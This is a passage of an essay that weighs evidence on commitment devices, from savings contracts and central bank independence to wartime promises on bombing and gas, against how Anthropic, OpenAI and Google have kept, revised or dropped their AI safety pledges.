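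After a year, people offered the SEED account had increased their savings at the bank by an average of 411 pesos (about $8) more than a control group, or roughly 80% of their starting savings. This average includes people who turned the account down, so the effect on those who opened one was presumably larger. But the estimate is imprecise and significant only at the 10% level. The bank also visited a third group and encouraged them to save in their existing accounts. On average, the SEED group's savings did not grow significantly more than this group's, but the share of people who increased their savings at all was 5.6 percentage points higher in the SEED group.

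The account let customers withdraw early for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, if they brought proof such as a hospital bill. Nobody used this escape clause in the first six months. This suggests that an escape clause need not ruin a promise if somebody else can verify the emergency. An AI company that says a reckless rival has left it no choice would find it much harder to produce comparable proof.

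SEED customers promised only to leave their deposits alone. After a year, half the accounts still held just the minimum opening deposit of 100 pesos. The bank also offered automatic transfers from customers' other accounts, but only two of the 202 customers accepted. Many said they did not use their other accounts regularly enough. A company could similarly accept a strict rule that covers little of what it does.

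The same bank later offered 781 smokers a harsher commitment contract, called CARES (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010, *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*). Smokers who signed paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, while those who failed or refused the test lost it all to charity. Only 83 people (11%) signed. By the end, they had staked on average about as much as six months of cigarettes would have cost.

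Six months after the contracts ended, the bank gave everyone it could find a surprise test with no deposits at stake. Smokers who had been offered a contract were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, a large improvement for a habit that is so hard to break. The control group's pass rate was between about 9% and 15%, depending on how the researchers treated people they couldn't test. Other smokers got cards with graphic pictures of the harm smoking does, but the cards had little effect.

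However, 66% of those who signed failed the test at six months and lost their money. They had made about seven deposits on average, compared with 21 for those who passed, so many had probably given up early or put little money at stake.

It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the penalty. J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines* notes that frequent visits from the bank's deposit collectors may have helped. In the largest wave of the experiment, 18.7% of the smokers tested in the offer group passed at 12 months, against 13.7% in the control group. Only nine of those who passed had signed a contract. Even if none of the nine would have quit without the contract, they account for less than three of the five percentage points. The rest must be due to chance or to an effect of the offer on people who refused it. Two of the researchers disclosed ties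 to a company that offers commitment contracts online.

*When Commitment Fails*, another Philippine study of savings contracts, suggests why so many people sign up for a commitment contract and then break it. People who only partly understood their lack of self-control tended to choose weak commitments and default on them. Those who understood it fully were more cautious about committing, but better at choosing a contract they would keep. If companies are similar, one that haggles over the terms of a pledge may be more likely to keep it than one that signs readily.

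### Deadlines and if-then plans

The evidence for milder commitment devices has weakened over time. In *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance*, Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002) asked whether people will set themselves deadlines with penalties and whether these help. In one study, 37 of 51 MBA students chose binding deadlines for their coursework. In another, 60 people proofread three texts over three weeks, earning 10 cents for each error they found and losing $1 for each day they were late. People given evenly spaced deadlines did best, followed by those who set their own, then those with only a final deadline.

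*Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”* (2026) repeated the proofreading study with 120 people and doubled the payments and penalties. Deadlines made almost no difference. People still wanted them, and 37 of the 40 who were allowed to set themselves early deadlines did so. But only 54 of the 120 handed in all three texts, whereas all 60 people in the original study did. The replication's 2024 preprint also describes oddities in the original data. Someone who finds many errors in one text should usually find many in the next. The correlations between the numbers of errors found in different texts were all above 0.8 in the new study, but mostly weak and sometimes negative in the original. The original proofreading result is therefore poor evidence that deadlines work.

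If-then commitments in AI resemble what psychologists call implementation intentions, plans of the form "if X happens, I will do Y". *If-then planning* (Bieleke, Keller and Gollwitzer, 2021) explains that such a plan makes X easier to notice and links it so closely to Y that the person starts Y almost automatically.

In 2006, Gollwitzer and Sheeran's *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* combined 94 tests of if-then plans and found that they improved goal achievement by an average of 0.65 standard deviations. That puts the typical planner ahead of about 74% of people without a plan, if scores follow a bell curve. A 2024 review of 642 tests by Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer found a smaller average effect of 0.36, or 0.27 for behaviour alone, according to The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation Intentions*. One statistical correction for bias reduced the overall figure to 0.15,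 which puts the typical planner ahead of only about 56%. Plans worked better when people rehearsed them and already cared about the goal, so a company might benefit from practising a pause.

Bieleke and colleagues describe experiments that are more like a crunch. Students planned to press a key as soon as they saw a card of a certain colour. When choosing the earliest matching card led to an unpleasant noise, those with an if-then plan still chose it about 70% of the time. When it lost them money, the rate fell from 72% early in the experiment to 31% by the end, no better than the 39% among students who had only a goal. Bieleke and colleagues see this as useful flexibility, since people should drop a plan when its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. But a pause pledge has to hold even when keeping it means heavy losses, and a plan alone probably won't be enough.

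The cue also has to be clear. The Behavioral Scientist warns that a plan such as "If I have time, then I will study" leaves the hardest decision unresolved. A pledge to stop if the risk becomes unacceptable has the same flaw.

### Handing the decision to a central bank

For organisations, the most thoroughly studied device is the independent central bank. A government benefits when people expect low inflation, because they then agree to modest rises in wages and prices. Once they have, the government can boost employment for a while by letting inflation rise. Kydland and Prescott described this kind of inconsistency. Many governments responded, especially in the 1990s, by giving control of interest rates to officials they could not easily overrule.

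The early evidence that independent central banks keep inflation lower looked strong. In 1993 Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8% in Spain and New Zealand, which had the least independent. Independence did not seem to reduce economic growth.

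Economists dispute whether central bank independence caused the low inflation. Adam Posen argued in 1993 that in some countries powerful groups that oppose inflation, particularly in finance, produce both the independent bank and the low inflation. In 1997 Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron found that independence explained little once they allowed for other differences between countries, such as openness to trade.

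Reforms give a somewhat better test, because researchers can compare the same country before and after. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues found in 2008 that central bank reforms reduced inflation most where politicians already faced moderate constraints. Politicians under weak constraints could ignore the new law, while countries with strong constraints already had fairly good policy. So central bank independence probably does some good, but it needs support from people who would object if the government interfered. An outside body with power over AI releases would presumably need similar support.

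Turkey gave its central bank legal independence in 2001, but the government later took back control. President Erdoğan, who wanted lower interest rates, dismissed three governors between 2019 and 2021. Inflation passed 80% in 2022. Energy prices were rising around the world that year, but few countries had inflation nearly as high.

Central banks can also rely on inflation figures published every month, and most people roughly agree on what inflation should be. Anyone with the power to pause AI development would have to judge a danger that experts dispute, without a long record of earlier decisions to learn from.

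### When a society tries to bind itself

Elster once gave independent central banks and regular elections as examples of a society binding itself. The comparison with Ulysses goes back at least to Spinoza, whom *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) quotes as writing that kings follow Ulysses when they tell their judges to disregard any royal command that breaks established law. But in *Ulises revisitado*, Elster admits that he had taken the idea more seriously than it deserved.

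One reason is that political rules usually bind people other than those who make them. Elster credits the historian Jens Arup Seip with the remark, "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster thinks this goes too far but is closer to the truth than his own earlier view. In 1789, for instance, Louis XVI used troops to threaten the French constituent assembly. The assembly's 1791 constitution then barred the king from bringing troops within about 59 kilometres of the legislature without its permission.

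That history also fits badly with the traditional claim that people bind themselves while calm, which *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster, 2003) discusses. People often write constitutions during or just after an upheaval, when they may not be calm themselves.

Seip's remark gives some reason to be wary when a leading AI company proposes an industry-wide rule, because the rule may restrict the company's rivals more than the company itself. It could still be a good rule, but the company's support would not show that it was willing to make a sacrifice.

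Elster also doubts that a society can enforce its commitments against itself. Somebody who inherits a fortune and fears wasting it can buy a certificate that the bank won't cash for a year. A society has no outside party to hold it to its commitments in this way, except perhaps an international body such as the International Monetary Fund. India's parliament regularly responded to defeats in the supreme court by amending the constitution. Germany's constitution forbids amendments to certain basic principles, but the article that forbids them is not on its own list of protected articles. On paper, at least, a parliament could repeal that article first and then amend the principles it protected.

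Elster still accepts some cases as real self-binding. In 1992 Czech legislators barred the government from running the central bank, even though the government came from their own majority. He also thinks rules can usefully slow people down without stopping them. In Norway, for example, one parliament must propose a constitutional amendment and a later one must adopt it.

Many constitutions also forbid amendments during a state of emergency, which is when Kydland and Prescott would have allowed faster changes. A pause pledge could work as these constitutions do, letting a company revise its policy freely in ordinary times but removing its power to weaken the policy once a trigger was close. The company would then be stuck with any mistakes it had not yet noticed.

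Very tight restraints can also provoke people into breaking them. Alexis de Tocqueville, who helped draft France's 1848 constitution, thought it safer to make orderly change easy. He compared the French to lunatics who might become enraged if tied up. The constitution barred the president from a second consecutive term and required a three-quarters majority for amendments. In 1851, after an attempt to amend it failed, President Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte seized power in a coup.

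A company can bind itself more firmly than a society can, because outside courts and regulators can enforce its promises. Elster's doubt about enforcement therefore applies mainly to governments. But a company that relies on a government to enforce a pause is only as firmly bound as the government is. In a crunch, the government might fear losing a race to another country and release the company from its promise, or even order it to continue development.

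## What AI companies have done with their own pledges

No AI company has yet faced the full test of a pause pledge, in which the conditions for pausing are met, a rival is close behind and pausing would lose the company its lead. So far, companies have faced only smaller tests, and have rewritten some pledges before any test came. Anthropic's RSP is the most useful case because the company has published every version and some of the people involved have argued about it in public.

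### The pledge and its escape clause

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. The policy listed the safeguards a model would need at each level of capability. Williams and Freund summarise it as a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company could not put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless the company's safeguards keep the risk acceptable.

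According to a commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's 2023 text already addressed rivals, stating that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose one. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI would help to stop it.

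METR, which developed the idea of such policies with Karnofsky, had suggested a broader exception. A developer could continue if it thought its rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous and had tried everything else, as long as it told its staff, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's exception was at first narrower than the one METR suggested, but Anthropic broadened it a year later.

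| Version | When Anthropic promised to pause or delay | When it could carry on anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Safeguards not ready for the next capability level | An "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0, October 2024 | The same | A rival has passed a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | It has a clear lead, or all its close rivals can show that they have contained the risk | All other cases |
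| 3.4, July 2026 | The same, and it "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases | All other cases |

The 2024 clause greatly weakened the pledge, because one careless rival near the same threshold could release Anthropic from it. But the clause was in a footnote, and many people still thought the pledge was binding. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them.

### Requirements that moved as they came closer

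Anthropic also changed what the policy required. After the first year, the company disclosed four minor lapses. For instance, its latest evaluations were three days late, and some lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. Anthropic responded to the lateness partly by extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six. The same revision added a threshold for AI that can do AI research, so it was not simply a relaxation.

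In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. Its reason was that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups. On 14 May it narrowed the security standard for its next set of safeguards, ASL-3, to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

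Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the ASL-3 safeguards in place, although it wasn't sure that the model had crossed the threshold for them. This is the best example so far of an AI company keeping an if-then commitment.

Anthropic changed the standard eight days before a release, which makes the success a little less impressive. It reasonably argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people tricking the model into helping with weapons, and that a few employees being able to steal the model made little difference. But Karnofsky recalls that some staff had thought the standard was supposed to stop technical employees with authorised access from stealing it, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. The timing is consistent with Anthropic either correcting a mistake or relaxing the standard to meet a deadline.

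### What version 3.0 left in place

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pause pledge. It promised to maintain its existing safeguards whatever its rivals did, but turned the more demanding requirements into recommendations for the whole industry, writing that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its stated reason was that the total risk depends on every developer.

Anthropic still makes two promises to delay, both in an appendix. They concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as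 good as theirs.

Neither promise covers an AI crunch, because when several companies are close together and one is careless, Anthropic has no clear lead and its rivals are not all safe. Uncertainty about rivals can also keep the promises from applying. If Anthropic has four close competitors, and each independently has an 80% chance of being careful and able to show it, the probability that all four qualify is only 41%.

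Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026 without adding a firm commitment to delay. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the company would strongly consider pausing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since given a similar assurance in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, but adds that if the company ever came to believe differently, "we would stop". Both assurances depend on what Anthropic's leaders believe at the time, which outsiders cannot check.

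Anthropic has also changed its threshold for a highly capable model. Under the old threshold, once a model could automate an entry-level researcher's work, the company had to show that it had dealt with the risk of misaligned AI. Anthropic said it was becoming hard to rule out that a model had crossed this threshold, and two weeks later it removed both the threshold and the duty in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The remaining threshold was AI that could compress two years of progress into one.

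In April Anthropic specified that the threshold referred to progress in AI as a whole, not the productivity of its researchers. In July it added that a model would not qualify by keeping progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. The company says the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and has been hard to define, which is plausible. Still, both clarifications ruled out readings under which Anthropic would have reached the threshold sooner.

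Anthropic has done better with the smaller promises that replaced the pledge. It promised to report on its models' risks every three to six months, and published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August. It also aimed to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists this goal as completed in October, almost three months early. The company judged its own success, but this is the sort of achievable target that Karnofsky had hoped would work.

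### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, was the commenter who had told Anthropic's staff that their security targets were impossible. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he says employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the RSP would hold the company to its commitments even when it was tempted to break them. By his account, when he accused Anthropic of breaking an earlier, vaguer promise not to push AI capabilities forward, employees replied that the RSP was an explicit commitment and that he should hold Anthropic to its thresholds. Habryka therefore sees version 3.0 as a broken promise, although the RSP always allowed revisions.

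Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety researcher whom Habryka quoted as an example, disputes this. Hubinger says he was answering someone who claimed that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. He says that it did, and that whether the company might later change the policy was a different question. Habryka compared this to a website that assures a worried user it will never share private messages, then uses its right to change its privacy policy and shares them. Few users would accept that the assurance had only described the policy at the time.

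Karnofsky accepts part of the complaint. He writes that it was easy to get the impression of a binding promise, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". But he also points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. When another commenter said people had made career decisions because of the pledge, he guessed there was some truth in this but said he had seen few specifics about who promised what. Habryka says Karnofsky's own statements have been consistent.

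Anthropic seems to have followed the letter of its policy, since it had reserved the right to change it and published the changes. If Habryka's account is accurate, though, its employees gave assurances that went well beyond the text, and people who relied on them have a fair complaint. The company benefited from looking responsible. Amodei writes that it has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He doesn't say how many had the pause pledge in mind, but this is the pattern economists worry about, in which a company gains trust from a promise long before it has to keep it.

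A pledge that a company's own board can revise shows what the company will do only while the board still agrees with it. For predicting how companies will act in a crunch, this matters more than whether Anthropic broke its word.

### Explaining the change

Karnofsky began pushing for the new policy in February 2025, and Anthropic adopted it a year later. The company had not yet reached the thresholds that would have been very burdensome, and he denies that high risk from current models prompted the change. Changed incentives or new information fit the timing better than a hot state, which would probably have faded long before the year was out.

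The timing is weaker evidence than it first appears, however. The leadership saw a reasonable chance of crossing the more demanding thresholds within two years, and they appeared close within nine months. Hunt's *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (2026) reports that in early November the company expected future models might soon reach its threshold for self-improving AI, though current ones had not. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) says the Financial Times reported later that month that Anthropic had activated part of the RSP.

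A year of deliberation also doesn't rule out the slower kind of misjudgement seen in the mug experiments. Anthropic had a much stronger position to protect in 2026 than in 2023, and may not have foreseen how attached it would become to that position.

New information explains some of the change. Karnofsky recalls that when Anthropic wrote the first RSP, hopes for strict regulation were near their peak. Prominent researchers had just begun to warn of catastrophe, and Britain was about to host an international summit on AI safety. At the time, one could reasonably have expected governments to bind every company before the pledge became hard to keep. Karnofsky also admits overestimating how clearly tests would reveal danger. But the main reason stated in the policy is that rivals might carry on, which Anthropic had foreseen in 2023.

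Perhaps nobody's judgement changed very much. Karnofsky writes that unilateral commitments to pause were never a good idea, and that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of these policies. If Anthropic's leaders privately agreed in 2023, they never meant to keep the pledge in a close race, so it didn't fail because of pressure. Karnofsky had not joined the company then, so his view doesn't show what they intended. His arrival slightly supports the explanation that new people had taken charge, though Amodei was chief executive throughout.

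Overall, Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge probably best fits the case of a company that does not want to be bound, even in advance, if its rival carries on. Williams and Freund, who had no lead to protect, also came to think that dropping the pledge was the best of Anthropic's options. Since a calm outsider could reach the same conclusion, we need not assume that the company's judgement was distorted.

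Records from 2023 would be the most direct way to check whether the leaders meant to keep the pledge. If they wrote then that they would pause even with a careless rival close behind, and thought they could accept the loss, they misjudged what they would later want. If they wrote that they would revise the policy before it became a burden, they were earning trust with a promise they did not plan to keep.

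The direction of the revisions also suggests that learning was not their only cause. A company that is honestly learning should sometimes find that a burdensome requirement was too weak. Anthropic has tightened many of its procedures. Its risk reports now cover some models that it uses only internally, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, can demand an outside review. But the requirements that could stop a model have mostly become looser. The main exception is the 2024 threshold for AI research, which the company later replaced and redefined.

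Anthropic's explanation that it dropped its pledge because rivals and governments were not interested in stopping may soon face a better test. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans to publish a policy framework on the speed of AI development. If the explanation is true, Anthropic should be willing to promise more now that other companies' leaders have also called for a slowdown. A firm promise to pause whenever named rivals do, with an agreed way of checking, would support the explanation. Such a promise would restrict Anthropic little unless the others stopped too, so a refusal to make one would suggest that it simply did not want to give up its lead.

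### OpenAI's promises

OpenAI's oldest promise is almost impossible to test. Its April 2018 charter warned that the late stages of building artificial general intelligence could become a race without time for precautions. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to succeeding first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The charter suggested a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger and left the details to case-by-case agreements.

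In 2026 OpenAI was still competing with Anthropic and Google. This isn't clearly a breach of its pledge to stop competing with a rival that shares its values, takes safety seriously enough and is close to success, because OpenAI itself decides whether a rival qualifies. Anthropic looks like an obvious candidate, but people who have competed for years can usually find reasons to doubt each other's values. The pledge also applies only when a rival is about to win, which is when it would be hardest to keep. Both the psychological and the economic arguments give reason to expect that OpenAI would break it then, so it would be unwise to count on it.

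In July 2023, OpenAI made a much more concrete promise, with no danger threshold to argue about. It set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out within four years how to align superintelligent AI, and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received the 20% of compute it was promised and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research.

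The promise covered a share of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, so it became easier to keep as the company's total grew, but OpenAI apparently still gave other uses priority. If the total doubled every year, for instance, the promised amount would equal 10% of it after one year and 1.25% after four.

Present bias explains this better than a hot state does, since no emergency forced it. A product or a training run would bring benefits sooner than alignment research, and because OpenAI had four years to deliver, no single refusal broke the promise. OpenAI had also already received whatever goodwill the announcement would bring. A change in who held power probably contributed, since Sutskever had joined the board's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. But if Fortune's account is right, the refusals began before the team's leaders left, so their departure cannot fully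 explain them. A schedule of quarterly amounts, checked by someone outside the company, would at least have made the failure visible earlier.

In April 2025 OpenAI added an escape clause to its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to the RSP. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and determine that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

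Adding the clause didn't break a promise, and it is more honest to write down an exception in advance than to find one later. The duty to announce any adjustment also gives critics and regulators a chance to react. But OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the conditions. The clause is also a response to the same incentive Anthropic cited, which is that a rival may carry on regardless. By the spring of 2025, both companies had made important safeguards depend partly on what their least careful competitor did.

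### Google's pledge on weapons

Google's pledge lasted longer, though it concerned how customers would use AI and not how fast the company would develop it. In 2018 thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew its contract. That June it published principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms.

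The pledge had some effect. That October Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the necessary government certifications, so the principles may not have been decisive.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. Two of its senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, wrote that there was now a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. World politics had become more dangerous since 2018, and some people at Google may sincerely have changed their minds about military work. But changed incentives explain the decision at least as well. The Pentagon's interest in AI was already clear in 2018, when it prompted the original protest. By 2025 the protest had passed and the contracts were still attractive.

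If a heated state played any part, it may have been in 2018, when Google made the pledge while much of its workforce was angry. People in a heated state misjudge what they will want later, just as calm people do. A company that makes a promise to end a crisis may never have wanted the promise for its own sake.

### Restraint that nobody had promised

Companies have also held back when no pledge required it. In April 2026, weeks after it dropped its pause pledge, Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the general public because the model was so good at hacking. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws in their software. The RSP had no threshold for hacking, and even the old version had only listed it as a subject the company was assessing.

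The decision supports Karnofsky's view that a company can respond to danger without a rigid rule. It was easier than a pause, though, because a working attack on a computer program is hard to dispute and Anthropic could keep developing its models. General users waited about two months for a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

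So far, how much a company would have to sacrifice seems to predict its behavior better than whether it made a promise. Anthropic introduced the ASL-3 safeguards after promising to and restricted Mythos without having promised to, and it could bear the sacrifice in both cases. But it withdrew the pledge that might have required it to stop development for years. OpenAI didn't deliver computing power it had promised, which shows that even a promise a company could manage to keep can fail if nobody enforces it. These are only a few cases, and a pledge may still have helped by getting the ASL-3 safeguards ready in time, as Karnofsky believes.

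A delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 comes closer to a pause. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), which quotes TechCrunch, the company put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security. But *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a delay to the model's release, and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. This difference matters because delaying training gives up progress as well as sales, whereas a company that only postpones a release can keep using the model to build the next one.

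It is hard to tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying its model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares jumped on the news, and that the AI safety community had been increasingly critical of it. Investors may have thought a six-week delay was worth it for better security, or for a better chance of laws that would slow everyone down. A short delay that makes a company more valuable is weak evidence of what it would do if a long one threatened its lead. Johnson reports that Amodei has said he could extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with the progress on safety and security by January. An extension would be stronger evidence of restraint, since rivals will by then have had six weeks to catch up.

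## What other promises made before a crisis show

No AI company has yet had to keep a pause pledge through a crunch, but crises have tested older promises by governments and scientists. Six well-documented cases are more useful for comparing what backed each promise under pressure than for estimating how often promises fail, because they were not chosen at random and historians write more about dramatic breaches than about promises nobody was tempted to break. Three of the cases date from the Second World War. Governments had made similar promises about bombing, poison gas and submarines, and largely kept only the one about gas.

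### Bombing civilians

On 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland, President Roosevelt (1939) asked every government that might join the war to promise publicly not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities from the air. The wording was absolute ("in no event, and under no circumstances"), but each government would be promising on the understanding that all its opponents would do the same.

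Britain, France and Germany all accepted the request. The British Embassy in Washington (1939) replied that this was already settled policy, on the same understanding. Bullitt (1939), the American ambassador in Paris, passed on France's reply, which reserved the right to respond if the enemy broke the rule. Hitler endorsed the request "unconditionally" but called it a "self-evident prerequisite" that opposing air forces do the same. Hansard's *War and Civilians German Declarations* (1939) records the British foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, reading Hitler's reply to the House of Lords.

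Germany was already bombing Polish towns. According to a British minister's answer in Hansard for 1 December 1943, its aircraft attacked Warsaw six times on the day of Roosevelt's appeal. In mid-September Germany announced that it would break resistance in Polish towns with every means it had. The communiqué, which Kirk (1939) cabled from the American embassy in Berlin, blamed the Polish authorities for urging townspeople to fight. The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1939) took it as Germany's real answer to Roosevelt. Roosevelt wrote in his *Message to the President of Poland on Bombing of Civilians* (1939) that he was deeply shocked, but he had no penalty to impose. Germany had decided for itself that the Poles' conduct released it from its promise, and Poland could not bomb German cities in return.

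On 13 September one peer told the House of Lords that Britain would never begin such attacks, even if "breaking our word" would bring "certain victory", according to Hansard. Gray, in *The Gloves Will Have To Come Off*, shows that the air force's senior officers, by contrast, expected the restrictions to be temporary, though they took the laws of war seriously. If Germany held back, they planned to attack warships, drop leaflets and "conserve resources until our hands are freed". Some weeks into the war the head of the air force, Cyril Newall, told a commander in France that German conduct in Poland had ended Britain's obligation under Roosevelt's appeal. He wrote that Britain's actions were now governed by "expediency", including its need to save its strength and the risk of retaliation.

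British bombers nevertheless kept to narrowly military targets until May 1940. The prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, wanted the moral advantage and thought that being able to blame Germany would be very valuable if the bombing of cities began. Bomber Command was also too small and badly equipped to achieve much. So for eight months Britain gave up very little by keeping its word.

On 10 May Germany attacked in the west, and Winston Churchill replaced Chamberlain. On 15 May the Cabinet approved the bombing of industrial targets in the Ruhr, where civilians were bound to be hit. It had refused to attack the Ruhr earlier in the war, partly because Britain might be accused of starting indiscriminate bombing, according to *Airpower in 20th Century*.

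Historians disagree about what prompted the British decision. German bombers had destroyed the centre of Rotterdam the day before, and early reports put the dead at 30,000. Sallagar (1969), in *The Road to Total War*, a study for the RAND Corporation, says the true figure was 980 and that the German commander on the spot had tried to call off the raid because the Dutch were about to surrender. He thinks the news from Rotterdam triggered the decision, but that Britain would have made it sooner or later anyway. *Conflitti Militari e Popolazioni Civili*, a volume of military history, argues from the Cabinet's files that the real cause was the collapse of the Allied armies, not Rotterdam.

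Both accounts fit a calculated breach better than a loss of control. The Cabinet debated for days, and the heads of the armed services had set out the options for air attack in July 1939. But anger probably made the decision easier, some of the information was false, and Chamberlain, the prime minister who had insisted on restraint, was no longer in office. Richard Overy, a historian of the air war, told Rees in *Area bombing* that Chamberlain considered deliberate attacks on civilian housing unacceptable until the day he left. All four ways of breaking a promise may therefore have played a part within a single week.

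The Cabinet had not approved attacks on civilians as such. The pre-war options had distinguished between purely military targets, targets "as closely related as possible" to military ones, and whatever would most damage the enemy's war effort regardless of civilian deaths. In May 1940 Britain moved from the first of these to the second. It took almost two more years to reach the third:

- In June 1940 new instructions told commanders to interpret "military" in the broadest sense.
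- In October 1940, after the German raids on London, a directive called for heavy destruction in large towns and centres of industry.
- In February 1942 the morale of the civilian population, and of industrial workers in particular, became the main target.

Sallagar calls this "escalation by omission". Heavy losses had forced the bombers to fly at night, when crews could rarely hit anything smaller than a town. Each new directive largely approved what the crews were already doing. To stop the escalation, ministers would have had to halt the bombing, and Britain then had almost no other way to attack Germany. Gray notes that the air minister was still telling Parliament in December 1943 that the policy had not changed.

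Retaliation was meant to protect both sides' cities, but it helped end the restraint once each side could take the other's mistakes as deliberate. In August 1940 German aircraft bombed London by accident. Britain raided Berlin in reply, and Hitler cited those raids as his reason for the all-out assault on London that began on 7 September. Sallagar thinks this was an excuse, and that Hitler needed a way out of an invasion he had announced but could not carry out. Sallagar also faults the British for assuming that the Germans shared their idea of measured, tit-for-tat reprisal.

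### Poison gas

In the same speech, Halifax read out a German promise about gas. The departing British ambassador had asked whether Germany would comply with the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. Germany answered that it would for the duration of the war, but reserved "full liberty of action" if the enemy broke the rule, according to Hansard. Britain had attached a similar reservation when it ratified the protocol.

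The gas promise was therefore about as conditional as the bombing one, and the same governments made it. Yet neither side used gas on a large scale on Europe's battlefields, although both had big stockpiles and fought for almost six years. Historians still dispute a few local incidents on the eastern front.

The promise did face pressure. In the summer of 1940, British commanders prepared to spray mustard gas on German troops if they landed on the beaches, even if Germany had not used it first. In July 1944, with flying bombs falling on London, Churchill asked for a "cold-blooded calculation" of whether using gas would benefit Britain. He noted that people had once considered the bombing of open cities forbidden too, and attributed the change to fashion. His military advisers recommended against using gas, largely because Germany would retaliate with it and the Allies would gain little.

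Germany had its own reasons not to use chemical weapons. It had invented nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but its experts told Hitler that the Allies probably had them too. By then Allied bombers could reach German cities far more easily than German bombers could reach British ones. Churchill and Roosevelt had both publicly threatened to retaliate.

Governments showed much less restraint towards people who could not retaliate. Italy had ratified the protocol but used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. Japan, which had signed without ratifying, used gas in China. Nazi Germany murdered millions of people in gas chambers while keeping its promise to the British. Fear of retaliation evidently restrained governments far more than the treaty or any moral objection to gas did.

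Retaliation protected soldiers from gas but did not protect cities from bombs, probably in part because the limit on gas was clearer. Schelling observed in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that "no gas" is a simple rule that both sides can recognise, while "some gas" raises questions about how much and where. Any use of gas was an obvious breach. But both sides were already bombing each other's forces, and nobody could say exactly where a railway yard ended and a town began.

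Countries also had less to gain from breaking a promise not to use gas. Gas slowed down the army that used it as well as the enemy, and most generals disliked it. Britain had a much stronger reason to bomb, because it had just lost its allies on the continent.

### Submarines against merchant ships

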